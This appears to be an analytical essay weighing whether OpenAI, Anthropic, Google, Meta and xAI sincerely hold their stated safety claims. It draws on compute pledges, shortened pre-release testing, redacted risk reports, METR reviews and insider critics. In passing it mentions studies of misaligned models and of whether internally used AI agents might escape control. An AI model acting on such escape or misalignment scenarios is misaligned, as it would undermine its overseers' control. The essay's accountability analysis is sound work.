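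The best evidence on the safety ratio concerns resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never provided the promised share. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do. By 2026, OpenAI was spending far more on monitoring, though Pachocki still considered alignment unsolved.

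The charter clause, from 2018, applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Since OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, it can easily avoid the clause. The company came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, then a board member, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. The idea lasted only days, and the board was responding to its own crisis, not applying the clause.

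The cap on returns was a clearer commitment, because investors had accepted it in their contracts. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept formal control, and under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a safety committee can halt a release. This power could be a stronger restraint than the cap if the committee uses it, but outsiders can't easily tell when the committee has considered halting a release.

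### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Many of Anthropic's early supporters believed it would stay near the frontier without advancing it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got this impression from Amodei. A writer who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 came away thinking Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move first. At least one person who later joined the company had instead understood the strategy to be thinking carefully about each release.

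Anthropic has not promised in any published document to stay behind its competitors, so the understanding that it would do so rests mainly on people's memories of private conversations. But the company did encourage that understanding in public. In March 2023, it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that summer Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that "we shouldn't be racing ahead".

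Investors got a different message from a pitch document, leaked in 2023, which predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The two messages are compatible, since a lab could build the best model and keep it private, or try to stay ahead of new entrants without trying to beat OpenAI. Still, researchers who wanted restraint and investors who wanted a winner could each interpret the lab's plans as what they hoped for.

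In March 2024, Anthropic presented Claude 3 as better than its rivals' models. Some readers objected that it beat GPT-4 only narrowly and lost to a newer version of GPT-4 on several tests. By April 2026, when Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend in hacking, Anthropic was clearly not a follower. Anthropic never announced this change in strategy, which counts against it more than the change itself.

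Anthropic has also changed its formal triggers. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an "updated threshold" for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. A threshold restrains a company less if the company can revise it while approaching it, though what the company learns sometimes gives it good reason to do so. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Within days, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This counts slightly in its favour, because it could have disputed the point for months.

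### Time to test before release

A company that relies on feedback from users should also take time to learn what it can before release. According to testers who spoke to the Financial Times, OpenAI allowed about six months for safety tests of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

The next big launch was much more hurried. In July 2024, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that the tests had met the company's standards, but that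 this was not the best way to run them.

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days for some tests, and that some testers would have less than a week with its model o3. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

A shorter test period may not mean less testing, since automation can do in a day what once took people weeks. But people need time to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. At that pace, OpenAI would often still be learning about one model when it released the next. For example, it planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

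OpenAI's cancellation of that launch shows that its testers could still stop a release in 2026. Over the whole period, though, the company gave its testers less time before each launch while it gained more evidence from users. Competition easily explains that combination, but OpenAI has not said why an argument about learning from deployment should lead to it.

Google and xAI have also released models before publishing their safety reports. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. It published both in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the tests and raise objections before the model is released, though the delay doesn't prove that the company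 skipped the tests.

### What they said in private

Musk's lawsuit has made many of OpenAI's early messages public, some in court filings and others in OpenAI's replies. The messages support OpenAI's claim that it feared its rivals. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship". The message was private, so they weren't writing to impress the public. They also told Musk that OpenAI should not be set up in a way that would let him become a dictator himself.

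In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, for "recruitment purposes", though OpenAI had publicly presented openness as a benefit to the world. He also gave a safety reason for future secrecy, that an unscrupulous group might use published research to build an unsafe AI that improved very suddenly. This gives some support to OpenAI's later account, which Brundage disputed, that its early caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. But Sutskever wrote three years before GPT-2 and did not mention any decision about releasing a model.

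In private notes from 2017, which the court made public in January 2026, Brockman also considered money, asking himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI said that Musk's side had taken such passages out of context. The notes concern how to organise the company rather than when to release a model, so they show a financial motive but not what it affected.

According to Keach Hagey's 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that the company's joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Altman also told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review, but the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea.

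If these accounts are accurate, Altman treated the safety review as an obstacle on at least one occasion. But in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's new board reported that the old board had not dismissed him out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The new board published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers dealt with the incidents that Hagey describes.

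The best insider evidence about Anthropic comes from Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) quotes him saying that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Anthropic gives the same reasoning in public, and Coxon thought it was a disastrous mistake. A critic of the company has therefore confirmed that its staff really believe its stated reason. His account doesn't show whether they would still believe it if it required them to give up the lead.

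Outsiders also hear only some of what insiders know. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped those terms after Kelsey Piper revealed them in Vox. That summer, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism, though without the threat to shares, and said it was removing those clauses. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Such dismissals may be justified, but they will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell anyone.

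### What they published and what they redacted

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 contains much that embarrasses the company. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months. The models were in use the whole time, which weakens the case for learning from use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company chose to reveal alarming facts it could have kept to itself. He adds that this assumes the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

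Outside reviewers can partly check that condition. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, with different access and different rights each time:

- In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. It published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original.
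- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither.
- In November, METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but this was the report that Anthropic heavily redacted.

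According to Brinsa, METR wrote that the November redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR did not request or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

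That defence combines a safety reason with a commercial one, and either would have been enough to justify the redactions. A British parliamentary committee's later request to Anthropic for the full report helps to separate the two. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, conceding that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

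A confidential copy would help rival labs only if someone leaked it, so the fear of speeding them up is a much weaker reason to refuse Byrne's second request than to refuse publication. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, and might offer to let the committee read the report without keeping a copy. If it refused again without offering an alternative, outsiders would have reason to think that commercial secrecy matters more to the company than it admits.

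OpenAI has published evidence against itself too. It reported that its method of forecasting a model's behaviour had failed its main preregistered test, and it disclosed its testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o. It was less welcoming of criticism from its own board. In 2023, Altman reprimanded Toner over the CSET paper she had co-written on costly signals. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's delay of Claude. Altman argued that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, but that weight would also have made it valuable.

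OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might get out of control. METR found that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. xAI did not take part.

### Do they accept the same reasons from rivals?

The clearest failure of this test on record, though only a partial one, is Altman's remark about "fear-based marketing", since OpenAI reportedly planned to restrict its own hacking model too.

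Employees have sometimes been fairer than their leaders when comparing their own company with its rivals. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless. He added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but at least tested their models and published something about the results.

Anthropic's proposals for new laws are a more demanding test of its reasons. Karpf complains that they all benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt practices it already has. This is true of embedded evaluators, but less true of a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, which would probably hold back the labs that are furthest ahead. But a limit that slows every lab equally also protects the leader from being overtaken. Anthropic would pass the test more convincingly if it backed a limit that applied to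 the leader first, or let someone else design the rule.

### The critics of autumn 2026

Coxon objected to the situation both companies had put themselves in. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence.

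This is unusually candid for a senior employee of a company about to sell shares, and it makes it hard to believe that such warnings are only marketing. It also makes the company's position harder to defend. ABC7 New York's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and they are already in tension if its own head of alignment science sees no plan yet.

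David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He criticized iterative deployment itself, and thought that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Bot Mutiny, he wrote that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing with the systems' capabilities. He told NPR that the company's culture was "broken", according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

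OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson's point, because stronger practices could make failures rarer while each one does more harm. OpenAI's 2023 promise to change its plans if the balance shifted was meant for this situation, and the company has never explained why the growing failures don't call for such a change.

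The broadest attack on Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build technology it calls dangerous, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signers included people who rarely agree, such as Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos. A few signers, including a co-founder of xAI, have built competing companies.

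The first accusation is accurate, and Anthropic hardly denies it. The second is half right, because Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause in February but published the new policy with its reasons. The word "quietly" fits the earlier change of strategy at the frontier much better. Whether the third accusation is accurate depends on the proposal.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei answers much of this in substance, with the idea of a race to the top and the assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible. The assurance is weak because Anthropic would judge this for itself. Karpf makes a similar objection to evaluators who work inside a lab at its invitation. He writes that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them, whereas badly paid evaluators with desks at Anthropic would end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur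 Andersen, the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators, which partly answers the objection, but until it does, Anthropic can change the terms whenever it likes.

### A finding for each company

A company may be sincere about one claim and not another, so the grades below apply to individual claims. They rate the evidence that the company believes the claim and acts on it, not whether the claim is true.

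| Company | Claim | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Real use teaches it how to make models safer | Moderate |
| OpenAI | It times its releases so that society can adapt | Weak |
| Anthropic | Its models may be extremely dangerous | Strong |
| Anthropic | It has to stay near the front to make AI safer | Moderate |
| Google | It tests models adequately before release | Too little to grade |
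| Meta | It manages the risks of its most capable models | Too little to grade |
| xAI | Safety shapes its releases | Weak |

OpenAI has learned from its failures, and some of those lessons have led it to stop a launch. But it has never shown that it waits for society to adapt to one model before releasing the next, and the shortened tests suggest that it often put launch dates ahead of testing. It's impossible to tell from the record how much of this was deliberate, because managers would have hurried whether they believed early release was safer or only wanted customers.

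Anthropic's staff clearly believe their own warnings, since they repeat them when it does the company no good. It is harder to judge why the company believes it must lead. The belief is sincere at least in part, but it is also very profitable, and the company loosened its promises as its position improved. Motivated reasoning would look like this from outside, but honest people might also act this way if they had discovered that nobody else would slow down. An observer could distinguish the two explanations only if Anthropic had to choose between acting on a serious safety concern and being in first place, and its sacrifices so far have been too small to involve that choice.

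Google and Meta let METR examine their internal use of AI, which xAI did not, but there have been too few leaks or visible sacrifices by either company to show why they release models. xAI gets a lower grade because it missed its own deadline and launched a leading model without publishing safety tests. Musk's support for a slowdown in September 2026 might mark a change, but outsiders have not yet seen xAI give anything up for it.
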